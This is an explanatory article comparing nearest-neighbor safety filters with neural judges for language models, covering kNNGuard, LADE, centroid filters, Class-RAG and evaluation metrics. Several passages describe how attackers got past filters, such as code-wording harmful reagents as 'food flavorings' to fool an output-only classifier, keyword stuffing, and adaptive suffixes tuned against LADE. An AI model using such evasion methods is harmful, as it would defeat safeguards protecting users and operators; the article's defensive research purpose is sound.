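# Nearest-neighbor safety filters alongside neural judges

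## How safety filters decide: trained weights and stored examples

A safety filter is a program that checks the requests users send to a language model and the answers the model writes, and allows or blocks each one. Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. A separate filter provides a second safeguard against jailbreaks.

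The usual filter is a neural judge, a trained neural network (often a language model) that labels a text safe or unsafe. What it has learned about danger is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted, and nobody can read those numbers to find out why it labeled a particular request unsafe. A nearest-neighbor filter instead stores labeled examples. It finds the ones most similar to the new text and uses their labels to decide, so every verdict is based on a short list of examples.

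### Before the model and after it

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defenses against jailbreaks, sorts filters by the point at which they act. A filter in front of the model examines the request, so a blocked request uses none of the main model's computing time. A filter behind the model examines the answer before the user sees it. Some filters instead examine the numbers that the model computes while it processes the request. Every filter either allows or blocks, and after a block the service typically sends a stock refusal in place of the answer.

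A filter's placement determines which text it can examine. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, at first ran one classifier on requests and another on answers. Attackers got around them by instructing the model to write "food flavorings" wherever it meant chemical reagents, which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that examined only the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the remedy, a single classifier that examines each answer together with its request. In tests with human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but used 50% more computation. The designer of a nearest-neighbor filter must likewise decide whether to store and compare requests, answers or whole exchanges.

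### What a neural judge does

Most neural judges still follow the pattern set by Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. The network takes in a text and a list of hazard categories, then generates either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a risk score. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current judges of this type have 1 to 9 billion weights and take seconds per text on an ordinary processor, so in practice they need a graphics chip.

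Much of the work of building a neural judge goes into its training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a judge for requests, available with 0.8 or 4 billion parameters and trained on about 1.26 million prompts. A judge that relies on keywords will block a journalist's question about weapons as well as a bomb-maker's. To prevent this, the developers paired every harmful subcategory with harmless prompts that cover the same topic in similar vocabulary and differ only in intent or framing.

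One judge in daily use screens biology questions to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched that model in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked because it considered missing a weapons request far worse than blocking a harmless question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how smaller AI classifiers check for requests in restricted areas of biology and for harmful outputs. When a classifier fires, the service passes the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. To narrow the block, staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on what it should restrict and allow. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still fired on dangerous material. Biology-related rerouting fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

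The rules in that story are in plain English, and anyone on the staff could argue about them. But the verdicts come from the weights, so applying a changed rule meant collecting new data and training the filter again. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, makes the same complaint about production filters in general, most of which are fine-tuned language models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this problem by taking the written policy as part of its input and reasoning from it each time, so an operator can edit the policy without changing the weights. It loses some accuracy, at least on harder risks, where OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled samples can still do better.

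### Texts as points in space

A nearest-neighbor filter measures how alike two texts are by comparing their representations. A representation is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model called an encoder produces from a text. Ronchetti uses two kinds. A small sentence encoder named all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gives 384 numbers per text. The hidden activations of a four-billion-parameter language model, which are the intermediate values it computes when predicting the next word, give 2,560 numbers at each layer. A model's output probabilities can also serve as a representation.

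A list of 384 numbers defines a point in 384-dimensional space, just as two numbers define a point on a sheet of paper, and distance works the same way in both. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching coordinates. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. It is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two points' distances from the origin. It is 1 for two points in the same direction from the origin, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

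The choice of distance measure can change which stored example counts as nearest. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) compares the points A = (1, 1), B = (5, 1) and C = (4, 4). By Euclidean distance, B is nearer to A, at 4 against 4.24 for C. By cosine distance, C is nearer, at 0 against about 0.17 for B, because A and C lie in the same direction. If the designer first scales every representation to length 1, as is common with text, the two measures rank neighbors identically.

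The filter still depends on its encoder. A question about treating a poisoning and a question about causing one share a topic and most of their words, so an encoder may well place them close together. If it places two texts at the same point, no voting rule can separate them.

### The k-nearest-neighbor rule and the fixed-radius rule

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea of predicting from the most similar past cases back to at least the eleventh century. The statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the modern rule in 1951. It finds the k stored examples closest to a new text, where k is a chosen whole number, usually odd, and gives the text the label that the majority of them carry.

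*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) describes classification using a ball that grows outward from the new point, taking in stored examples as it expands. With k = 5, the new point gets the first label to reach three examples inside the ball. If both labels reach three at the same distance, the paper's definition assigns the positive label. A designer who makes "unsafe" the positive label therefore chooses to block when there is a tie.

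The fixed-radius rule counts the vote of every stored example within a distance r of the request, where r is set in advance by the designer. There may be hundreds of examples within r in a crowded region and none in an empty one, in which case the rule gives no answer and the designer has to supply a default. The k-nearest-neighbor rule always has examples to count, but it returns a verdict even when the closest one is far away and has little to do with the request. Many practical filters use a simpler fixed-radius rule that blocks a text if any unsafe example lies within r.

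Statisticians call both rules nonparametric. In a parametric method, training reduces the data to a fixed set of weights, and the data can then be discarded. Here the stored data determine each decision and must stay available, which is why Cunningham and Delany also list the name "memory-based" classification. Adding an example to the store changes verdicts in its neighborhood at once, with no training run. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) presents this as the main advantage of its filter, which stores 100 prompts and can be adapted to a new subject by swapping them. Only the last step is nonparametric, however. The encoder is nearly always a trained network, with weights as hard to interpret as those of any neural judge.

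The nearest-neighbor rule is simple, but it has a well-known theoretical guarantee. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of stored examples grows without limit, the rule with k = 1 makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. The guarantee applies when new inputs come from the same distribution as the stored examples, and people who write jailbreaks have a strong incentive to violate that condition.

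### One decision, worked through

Suppose that a request arrives and that its five nearest stored examples are these:

| Label of stored example | Distance *d* | Weight 1/*d* |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Unsafe | 0.15 | 6.67 |
| Safe | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| Safe | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Unsafe | 0.30 | 3.33 |

A plain vote gives 3 to 2 for unsafe, or a risk score of 3/5 = 0.60. That treats the example at 0.30 as equal to the one at 0.10, which is three times as close. The common correction weights each vote by 1/*d*. Ronchetti sets out the score in this form, with cosine distance for *d*:

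risk score = (sum of 1/*d* over the unsafe neighbors) ÷ (sum of 1/*d* over all *k* neighbors)

The unsafe neighbors now contribute 20 and the safe ones 9, and the score is 20/29, or 0.69. The single closest example supplies about a third of all the weight, and a reviewer who doubts the verdict would do well to look at that one first. (A stored example identical to the request has distance 0 and an undefined weight, so real programs need some small fix for exact matches.)

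Weightings other than 1/*d* are possible. With 1/*d*², which Cunningham and Delany mention as a way to reduce the pull of distant neighbors, the score rises to 0.79. With their exponential weighting, in which a vote counts for *e* to the power −*d*, it drops to 0.61. A service that blocks everything above 0.50 would block the request under the plain vote and all three weightings. A service that blocks above 0.65 would block it only under 1/*d* and 1/*d*².

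The fixed-radius rule is just as sensitive to its setting. With the same stored examples, the vote is 2 to 1 for unsafe at r = 0.20, counting examples exactly at the limit, and tied 2 to 2 at r = 0.25. At r = 0.05, no examples fall within the radius, so there is no vote. A record of a filter's decision therefore needs to include the rule and its settings as well as the neighbors, or nobody can reproduce the decision.

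### How researchers score a filter

A filter can miss inputs it should block or block inputs it should allow. A score that counts only one of these errors is easy to game. For example, a filter that blocks every input would get a perfect score for stopping attacks.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get past the defense. Authors differ on what the defense includes. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model goes on to produce harmful content, and they call the share that gets past the filter alone the pass guardrail rate. Their attack success rate can be low simply because the model behind the filter refuses well. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the defense blocks. Anthropic reports that the first version of its constitutional classifiers, from 2025, reduced the attack success rate from 86% for the unguarded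 model to 4.4%, and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The later version refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of blocked requests that were unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe requests that the filter blocked. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it stays low if either one is low. Papers report F1 more than any other figure, often out of 100, and it depends heavily on the test set. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained their judge, LR-Guard, on the Aegis 2.0 dataset. It scored 88.0 on test prompts from that dataset and 70.4 on ToxicChat, a collection of user conversations. The same design trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7 there.

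F1 also depends on the proportion of requests that are unsafe. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model averages an F1 of 90.9 over seven benchmarks, missing 9.5% of unsafe prompts and blocking 4.3% of harmless ones. If a thousand out of a million requests were unsafe, a model with those error rates would catch 905 of them but also block about 43,000 harmless requests, giving a precision of around 2% and an F1 of around 4 out of 100. This estimate is too low, because benchmarks contain many borderline prompts and ordinary traffic is mostly easy, but it does explain why a company with many users cares about hundredths of a percent. The benchmarks also contain labeling errors. When the developers reviewed the model's remaining errors, they found that most of the apparent misses were mislabeled prompts.

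All of the measures so far require a threshold, a score above which the filter blocks. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a random unsafe input scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three unsafe requests score 0.90, 0.69 and 0.40 and two harmless ones score 0.50 and 0.10, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83. Ronchetti reports AUROC to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold. A deployed filter still needs a threshold, usually one with very few false refusals, and a good AUROC does not guarantee good performance at that threshold.

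The area under the precision-recall curve also covers all thresholds, summarizing how precision changes as the designer lowers the threshold to raise recall. A filter that guesses at random gets an area equal to the proportion of unsafe inputs, which is 0.5 on a balanced test and 0.001 if one request in a thousand is unsafe. This makes the area the more informative measure when attacks are rare, but it also means that areas from test sets with different proportions of unsafe inputs aren't comparable.

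### The claim to be tested

A filter could do well on all of these measures without showing a reviewer why it blocked a given request. Some neural judges give written reasons, but as Islam and colleagues acknowledge, these do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its decision. In their system, a separate component reconstructs the reasoning on demand after the verdict, and its output does not affect the decision. A reviewer can find that text persuasive and still learn little about how the weights produced the verdict.

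Once the encoder has converted the text to numbers, the verdict in the worked example depends only on the neighbors, so a reviewer can redo the calculation by hand, find and correct a wrong label, and see what changes. Cunningham and Delany count this transparency among the method's main advantages, provided that analyzing the neighbors is useful as an explanation. Barceló and colleagues consider it overly simplistic to call the method "self-interpretable", as is usually done, since a neighbor with hundreds or thousands of features may itself be too complex for a person to interpret. A person can at least read a stored text example, but reading it does not reveal which of the 384 numbers made it a neighbor. The claim at issue is therefore that a filter that decides from stored examples is easier to check than a judge that decides from trained weights, even though the filter relies on an encoder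 that nobody can read either.

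## Filters that decide by vote or distance alone

Nearest-neighbor filters differ mainly in whether they compare sentence embeddings, hidden activations or output probabilities. In all the filters below, the verdict comes from a vote or a distance, and no neural judge reviews it.

### Neighbors among sentence embeddings

The simplest design stores known jailbreaks and harmless prompts as vectors in a vector database. The filter encodes each new prompt the same way, finds the stored examples nearest to it, and classifies it by a vote among them. Vigil, an open-source "firewall" for language models, includes a filter of this kind.

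*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) tests the design against trained classifiers that also work on embeddings. The experiments date from December 2024, so their comparisons with neural judges are outdated, but the comparison among ways of using embeddings is still informative. The two NVIDIA researchers gathered 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, and kept a fifth for testing. They tried four encoders and several values of k. Cosine similarity worked far better than Euclidean distance, which suggests that the embeddings varied in length.

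| Classifier | Encoder | F1 | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor, *k* = 1 | NV-Embed | 79.3 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Nearest neighbors, *k* = 10 | NV-Embed | 75.4 | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Small neural network | NV-Embed | 82.4 | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| Random forest | Snowflake | 83.3 | 21.9% | 0.9% |

A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree compares coordinates of the embedding with cut-off values, one at a time, until it classifies the prompt. The forest blocked less than a third as many harmless prompts as the single nearest neighbor did, but missed nearly twice as many jailbreaks. The encoder may account for part of the forest's lead in F1. On NV-Embed, the encoder that worked best for the nearest-neighbor filters, the best trained classifier was only three points ahead.

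The forest's verdicts cannot be traced to single training examples. The training prompts determined which coordinates the trees check and where the cut-offs lie, but the finished forest contains no prompts. A reviewer could list every cut-off that a blocked request exceeded and learn only that, say, coordinate 212 was above 0.03. If the verdict is wrong, the operator has no stored example to relabel and must retrain the forest, though this takes much less compute than retraining a neural judge.

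NVIDIA accepted that trade in NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, which its documentation describes as a random forest on Snowflake embeddings. In research tests, this type of forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat but only 4% of those in JailbreakHub. The JailbreakHub test may have been easier than it looks, because that collection comes from the same researchers as most of the training prompts. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) compares seven trained classifiers over embeddings as local filters that need little computing power.

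### Class averages

A filter can also keep only the average of a class, called its centroid. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built such a filter for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export control, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. They wanted to stop people from using the chatbot as a free general-purpose model, so the filter blocks anything off-topic, harmful or not. It averages the embeddings of 86 genuine questions and refuses any request whose cosine similarity to that average is below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that best separated the 86 questions from 86 off-topic ones.

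The dot product of a request with the average of the stored examples equals the average of its dot products with each example. If all the representations have length 1, the filter's score is therefore the request's average similarity to all 86 questions, multiplied by a constant. Every question contributes to every verdict, so a reviewer cannot trace a verdict to a few of them.

Averaging also relies on the class forming a single cluster. Suppose half the genuine questions lie at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). A request identical to a stored question has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to that average, while an off-topic request at (1, 1) has a similarity of 1. A nearest-neighbor vote on the same examples would classify the genuine question correctly.

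The researchers tested the filter against keyword stuffing, in which a user adds on-topic words to an off-topic question. They put one to five random export-control terms in front of each of 336 off-topic questions. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the two classes. With the best encoder, bge-multilingual-gemma2, the centroid filter refused at least 98.5% of the questions however many terms they added. The support vector machine's refusal rate with the same encoder fell from 98.2% with one term to 51.5% with five.

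Rzepka and colleagues argue that a centroid works as a "purity filter", because stray keywords dilute a question and push it away from the center of the topic. Their results for the other four encoders count against this as a general rule. With five added terms, the support vector machine refused more of the 336 questions than the centroid filter on all four. On multilingual-e5-large-instruct, for example, the centroid filter refused 9% and the support vector machine 68%. There the keywords evidently pulled the questions toward the center. The researchers measured only refusals of off-topic questions. They used all 86 genuine questions to set up the filter, so they had none left to test how many new ones it would turn away.

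### Hidden activations: kNNGuard

Abdelfattah and colleagues point out that sentence embeddings can fail to separate a harmless programming question from a request to run malicious code. Their filter, kNNGuard, therefore also uses the hidden activations of an ordinary language model whose weights stay fixed.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of activations for every token. In kNNGuard, as Ronchetti describes it, the example store holds 50 prompts that the operator wants to allow and 50 to reject. The filter adds an instruction before each prompt telling the model to classify it as on-topic or off-topic, then runs the model without generating an answer. It saves the last token's activations at nine evenly spaced layers.

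Those activations come from the point where the model would begin to write its classification, so they probably already contain much of that classification. This makes kNNGuard closer to neural judges than its voting rule suggests. The instruction is optional, but it helps separate the two classes.

Some coordinates vary far more than others and would dominate any distance, so the filter standardizes each one. It subtracts the coordinate's mean over the 100 stored prompts and divides by its standard deviation. If a coordinate has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, an activation of 55 becomes 1.5. The filter then scales each list to length 1 and uses cosine distance.

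Layers differ in how well they separate the classes, and kNNGuard weights each by its Fisher ratio *J*:

*J* = (squared distance between the two class averages) ÷ (average squared distance of the allowed prompts from their own average + the same for the rejected prompts)

*J* is large when the classes lie far apart and each is compact. The filter turns these ratios into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power *J* for each layer and dividing by the sum over all nine. With only three layers and ratios of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2, the weights would be 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so a layer that hardly separates the classes still keeps a noticeable share.

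When a request arrives, the filter finds the 13 stored prompts nearest to it at each layer and calculates the inverse-distance score from the worked example in the previous section. If the three layers gave scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the weighted activation score would be 0.75. In parallel, the filter runs the same vote once on ordinary sentence embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

kNNGuard combines its two scores according to their confidence, measured as distance from 0.5. If the confidences differ by more than 0.1, the filter uses only the more confident score. Otherwise it averages the two, weighted by confidence. For example, an activation score of 0.75 and an embedding score of 0.45 have confidences of 0.25 and 0.05, so the result is 0.75. If the embedding score were 0.30, its confidence would be 0.20, and the result would be the weighted average, (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.30) ÷ 0.45 =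 0.55. However, a lopsided vote can be wrong, and an uninformative representation can still produce confident scores.

### How well kNNGuard works

Abdelfattah and colleagues, who work at the AI security company Mindgard and at Lancaster University, tested kNNGuard on six kinds of task. It was excellent at keeping a chatbot on topic, with F1 scores of 99.1 for code instructions, 99.3 for code outputs and 95.3 for medical prompts, and it blocked at most 0.9% of the permitted inputs in each. The other three tasks were general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection (text that smuggles in instructions for the model to follow). The average F1 over all six was 87.4. If that is a plain average, the three safety and security tasks average about 77, and the topical tasks raise the overall figure considerably.

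Two fine-tuned judges from NVIDIA scored lower. Llama Nemotron Topic Guard scored 82.7 and Llama Nemotron Safety Guard scored 79.2, although each was tested only on the tasks relevant to it. The false refusal rate and the share of attacks missed add up to 26.3% for kNNGuard, 44.2% for Topic Guard and 35.9% for Safety Guard. kNNGuard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 126 for Topic Guard and 455 for Safety Guard.

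In Ronchetti's independent tests, harm was also harder to detect than topic. On short prompts from Aegis 2.0, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, the score combining activations and embeddings had an AUROC of 0.81 with the language model Qwen3.5-4B as encoder and 0.75 with Gemma-4-E4B-it. Activations alone gave 0.78 and 0.71, so the embeddings contributed. The activation score is much worse on inputs of more than a thousand tokens.

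Activations worked far better than embeddings on a different task, detecting answers that a passage did not support. Ronchetti gave the filter the passage, a question and an answer. On short inputs, the activation vote reached an AUROC above 0.99 with both models, while the embedding vote scored about 0.52, close to guessing. A sentence encoder can represent a correct answer and an invented one in much the same way. The language model was told to check the answer against the passage, and its activations reflect that comparison.

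The case for kNNGuard rests as much on speed of adaptation as on accuracy. Building a store of 100 prompts took 7.95 seconds. Abdelfattah and colleagues compare this with the 6.97 hours it took to fine-tune the same model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. kNNGuard was more than 3,000 times faster, but the fine-tuning used 13,854 prompts. Building a kNNGuard store from the same 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, about 60 times faster than fine-tuning. The rest of the saving comes from needing fewer examples. These times exclude the time people spend choosing and labeling the examples.

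Changing the stored prompts also has wider effects than in a plain nearest-neighbor filter. The means, standard deviations and layer weights all depend on the 100 stored prompts, so replacing one slightly alters every distance and every layer's influence. An operator who swaps an example to correct one verdict should recheck others, including verdicts on prompts far from that example.

Related filters use the same kind of representation. Ronchetti groups kNNGuard with *SALLIE* (2026), which screens both text and images for jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) applies the centroid idea inside the model, comparing a prompt's activations with one safe average and one unsafe average. Its filter uses Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the examples vary a lot. Like any centroid filter,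 it doesn't provide a list of neighbors.

### Output probabilities: LADE

Before a language model writes the first token of its answer, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After a harmful request, a model with safety training will likely give high probabilities to openings such as "Sorry" or "I". In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) found useful information in the less likely tokens as well. Their filter, LADE, compares requests by these probabilities and needs neither a separate encoder nor access to hidden activations.

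The filter first selects the 500 tokens whose average probability after harmful requests differs most from their average after harmless ones. When it used only obvious refusal words, LADE wrongly blocked 39% of harmless requests to Mistral-7B-Instruct and 46% to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Adding the other selected tokens raised overall accuracy from 0.76 to 0.92 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.97 on Qwen2.

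One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied the 500 tokens for all the others. Since models split words differently, LADE translates each token into the vocabulary of the protected model. If a token breaks into several pieces, LADE uses the first meaningful one. If several tokens map to the same one, it reduces the weight of the duplicates. The selection transferred well, with an average accuracy of 0.966 over all 36 pairings of six models.

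A request's representation is the list of its 500 token probabilities, divided by their sum. LADE stores these lists for harmful requests only, on the ground that harmful requests form a tight cluster while harmless ones vary too widely to sample. It then applies a distance rule:

block if (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄ + *d*₅) ÷ 5 ≤ *τ*

Here *d*₁ to *d*₅ are the Euclidean distances to the five nearest stored requests. The designers set the threshold *τ* so that about 90% of the stored examples would themselves count as harmful. Distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09 have a mean of 0.05, so LADE would block the request at a threshold of 0.06 but not at 0.04.

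This rule allows whatever is unfamiliar, whereas the export-control filter stores only permitted questions and blocks anything unlike them. kNNGuard stores both classes and takes a vote even when every stored prompt is far away. An operator who worries more about new kinds of attack than about annoying customers has reason to store only permitted examples, if the permitted uses are narrow enough to collect examples of.

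### LADE against neural judges

Lee and colleagues compared LADE with three neural judges, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the protected model. The table gives the share of inputs that LADE and the two stronger judges classified correctly. Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller judge with 86 million parameters, averaged 0.575.

| Test | LADE | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.931 |
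| StrongReject (harmful requests) | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.914 |
| AutoDAN (jailbreak) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.730 |
| DeepInception (jailbreak) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| GCG (jailbreak) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.917 |
| LIAR (jailbreak) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| PAIR (jailbreak) | 0.780 | 0.553 | 0.297 |
| MMLU (harmless questions) | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.966 |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
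| GSM8K (harmless math problems) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Average | 0.969 | 0.947 | 0.852 |

WildGuard was better on harmful requests in plain wording. LADE's higher average depends on PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Without PAIR, WildGuard's average would be higher, at 0.991 to LADE's 0.990.

The test also favored LADE in two ways. Lee and colleagues chose LADE's settings, including the 90% level for the threshold, after comparing results on the benchmarks. Lowering that level to 88% reduced accuracy, averaged over six protected models, from 0.966 to 0.941, a loss about as large as LADE's lead over WildGuard. They also compared LADE with WildGuard, which dates from 2024, but not with the newer Qwen3Guard, which they used to grade the models' answers.

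The savings in computation are clearer. The protected model has to calculate its first-token probabilities anyway, so LADE adds little computation. It took 34 milliseconds per request on one graphics card, compared with 86 for Llama Guard 4 and 553 for WildGuard, and it needed no memory for a second model. It also works when a service reveals probabilities for only the most likely tokens. With the top 20, it made the same decision as with the full list on 6,998 of 6,999 requests.

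LADE was less reliable on some other protected models. On Gemma-7B-it, it reduced the harmful AdvBench requests the model answered from 438 to 29 out of 520, but it did almost nothing against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves fluent jailbreak prompts. The model answered 41 of 50 AutoDAN prompts with LADE and 42 without it. On Mistral, the service refused 82 of 500 harmless Alpaca instructions with LADE and 10 without it. LADE also blocked 14% of harmless medical questions on Qwen2 and 13% on Mistral, compared with 4% on Llama 3.

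### A filter that depends on the model's safety training

LADE was less accurate on Gemma-7B, a base model trained only to continue text, than on Gemma-7B-it, the same model after further training to follow instructions and behave safely. Its average accuracy was 0.684 on the base model, where it missed every AdvBench request, and 0.940 on the trained version. Lee and colleagues conclude that LADE depends on signals that safety training puts into the probabilities. The comparison does not completely isolate safety training, because a base model has not learned to answer requests at all, and its first token may be a continuation of the question. Either way, removing or weakening the protected model's training is likely to weaken the filter too.

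LADE can therefore only partly make up for gaps in the model's training. It does detect many requests the model would have answered, as the AdvBench result on Gemma-7B-it shows. The probabilities can shift after a harmful request even if the most likely answer is still helpful. In another test, Lee and colleagues selected the 500 tokens using only the 19 harmful requests that Llama 3 had not refused. Most of the tokens were the same, and accuracy barely changed.

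LADE fails on harmful requests when safety training hasn't changed the protected model's probabilities for them. It let through a request from a parent who wanted to convince two children that too much phone use would give them cancer, as well as requests for confident predictions of gold prices or property markets. Lee and colleagues attribute these misses to safety training that concentrates on explicit harm. An operator therefore cannot expect stored examples alone to make LADE enforce unusual rules well, such as a ban on financial forecasts, because the protected model's probabilities may be similar for forbidden and permitted requests.

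The same dependence helps LADE under attack. To fool it, an attacker must change the protected model's own first-token probabilities and still get a harmful answer, whereas an attacker can fool a separate judge without affecting that model. Lee and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew LADE's tokens, stored examples and threshold. The attacker searched for a meaningless ending to each request that would make Llama 3 comply and also move the request away from the stored examples. LADE missed 26 of 50 requests but caught the other 24. Against comparable attacks, WildGuard caught 11 and the other judges at most one.

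Example stores are attractive because they can be repaired by adding the attacks they missed. Lee and colleagues also tested this repair, adding AutoDAN prompts that had evaded LADE to its store. Without any retraining, LADE then caught 93.5% of other AutoDAN prompts, up from 42.0%, while its false refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. When they repeated the optimized attack, LADE caught 48% with the enlarged store, compared with 24% with the original. The additions still helped against an attacker who adapted to them, but far less.

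### What an auditor can inspect

An auditor who questions a verdict from an embedding filter can get a short list of prompts with their labels and distances. With k = 1, the list has one entry, and relabeling that entry reverses the verdict. The centroid filter gives only a similarity score and a threshold. An operator who has kept the 86 questions could rank them by similarity to the request, but the ranking would overstate the influence of the top few because the centroid is the average of all 86.

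The record for kNNGuard is longer because it lists 13 neighbors at each of nine layers, or 117 entries, plus 13 from the embedding vote, all drawn from the same 100 prompts. The neighbors can differ between layers, so a prompt may count heavily at one layer and be absent from another. Because the activation score is a weighted sum, an operator could add up each prompt's share across the nine layers and give the auditor a single ranked list. The record should also state which representation decided the verdict. If the activation score alone decided it, the embedding neighbors had no effect, even if they look persuasive.

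LADE can show the five nearest harmful prompts, their mean distance and the threshold. When it allows a request, it can show only that no harmful cluster was close enough, because it stores no safe examples. But each of LADE's 500 coordinates is the probability of a particular token, which a person can look up. Lee and colleagues did this when they investigated the AutoDAN failure on Gemma-7B-it, and found that the attack had concentrated probability on one token that the stored harmful requests rarely activate.

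The neighbors may be harder to interpret, because LADE places requests close together when the protected model reacts to them similarly, whatever their subjects. The 82 harmless instructions that LADE blocked on Mistral were very close to the harmful examples, at a median of 7% of the threshold distance. On Llama 3, LADE blocked just one of those 82. An auditor on the Mistral service would see an ordinary instruction beside five harmful prompts at tiny distances, and could tell that the verdict was wrong but not why the model had reacted to them similarly.

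## Neural judges that read retrieved examples

A vote or a distance threshold uses only distances and labels, so it can block an ordinary instruction that lies close to harmful ones, as LADE did on Mistral. A retrieval-fed judge also uses the wording of the request and the stored examples. The system still finds the nearest examples, then copies their text and labels into the prompt of a neural judge, which uses them to judge the new request.

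This design combines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with in-context learning. RAG looks up relevant text and adds it to a language model's prompt. In-context learning is the model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Together they let new examples take effect without retraining, which is the main convenience of a nearest-neighbor filter.

### Why the hybrid is not a nearest-neighbor classifier

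The two designs can share a store, an encoder and a retrieval step and still calculate different things:

nearest-neighbor filter: verdict = *V*(distances and labels of the *k* neighbors)

retrieval-fed judge: verdict = *J*(request, text and labels of the *k* neighbors; weights)

*V* is a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, and the request affects it only through the distances. *J* is a neural network with billions of weights that reads the request itself. The stored examples are only evidence for *J*, which may follow, misread or ignore them.

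Reversing every label in the store shows the difference between a vote and a retrieval-fed judge. In a vote, weighted or not, a risk score of *s* becomes 1 − *s*. The request from the worked example would drop from 0.69 to 0.31, and with a threshold of 0.50, every verdict except an exact tie would change. If a retrieval-fed judge keeps some of its verdicts, those verdicts came from something other than the labels.

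### Class-RAG

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that Meta built in 2024. The paper compares it with judges that are now long out of date, but its result on the reversed-label test is still instructive.

Each entry in Class-RAG's store contains a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label, written by a larger language model. The prompts came from CoPro, a dataset of prompts for image generators. For each concept in the dataset, the researchers separately sorted the safe and unsafe prompts into seven clusters each, then kept the most central prompt of each cluster. This reduced 61,128 training prompts to 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries.

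When a request arrives, the system retrieves the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones, so a plain vote among the four would always be tied. The judge, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, gets the entries' text, labels and explanations but not their distances, so it has to decide from the content.

One training example shows how fine the distinctions can be. The request describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel through tissue. The nearest unsafe entry is almost the same sentence, with an explanation that surgery may trigger or glorify self-harm. The nearest safe entry gives the surgeon a "confident" hand, with an explanation that the scene is neutral and professional. The expected answer is "unsafe". An operator who saw these entries would probably want to relabel some of them, and could easily do so in the store. Another entry in the paper has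 an error message where its explanation should be.

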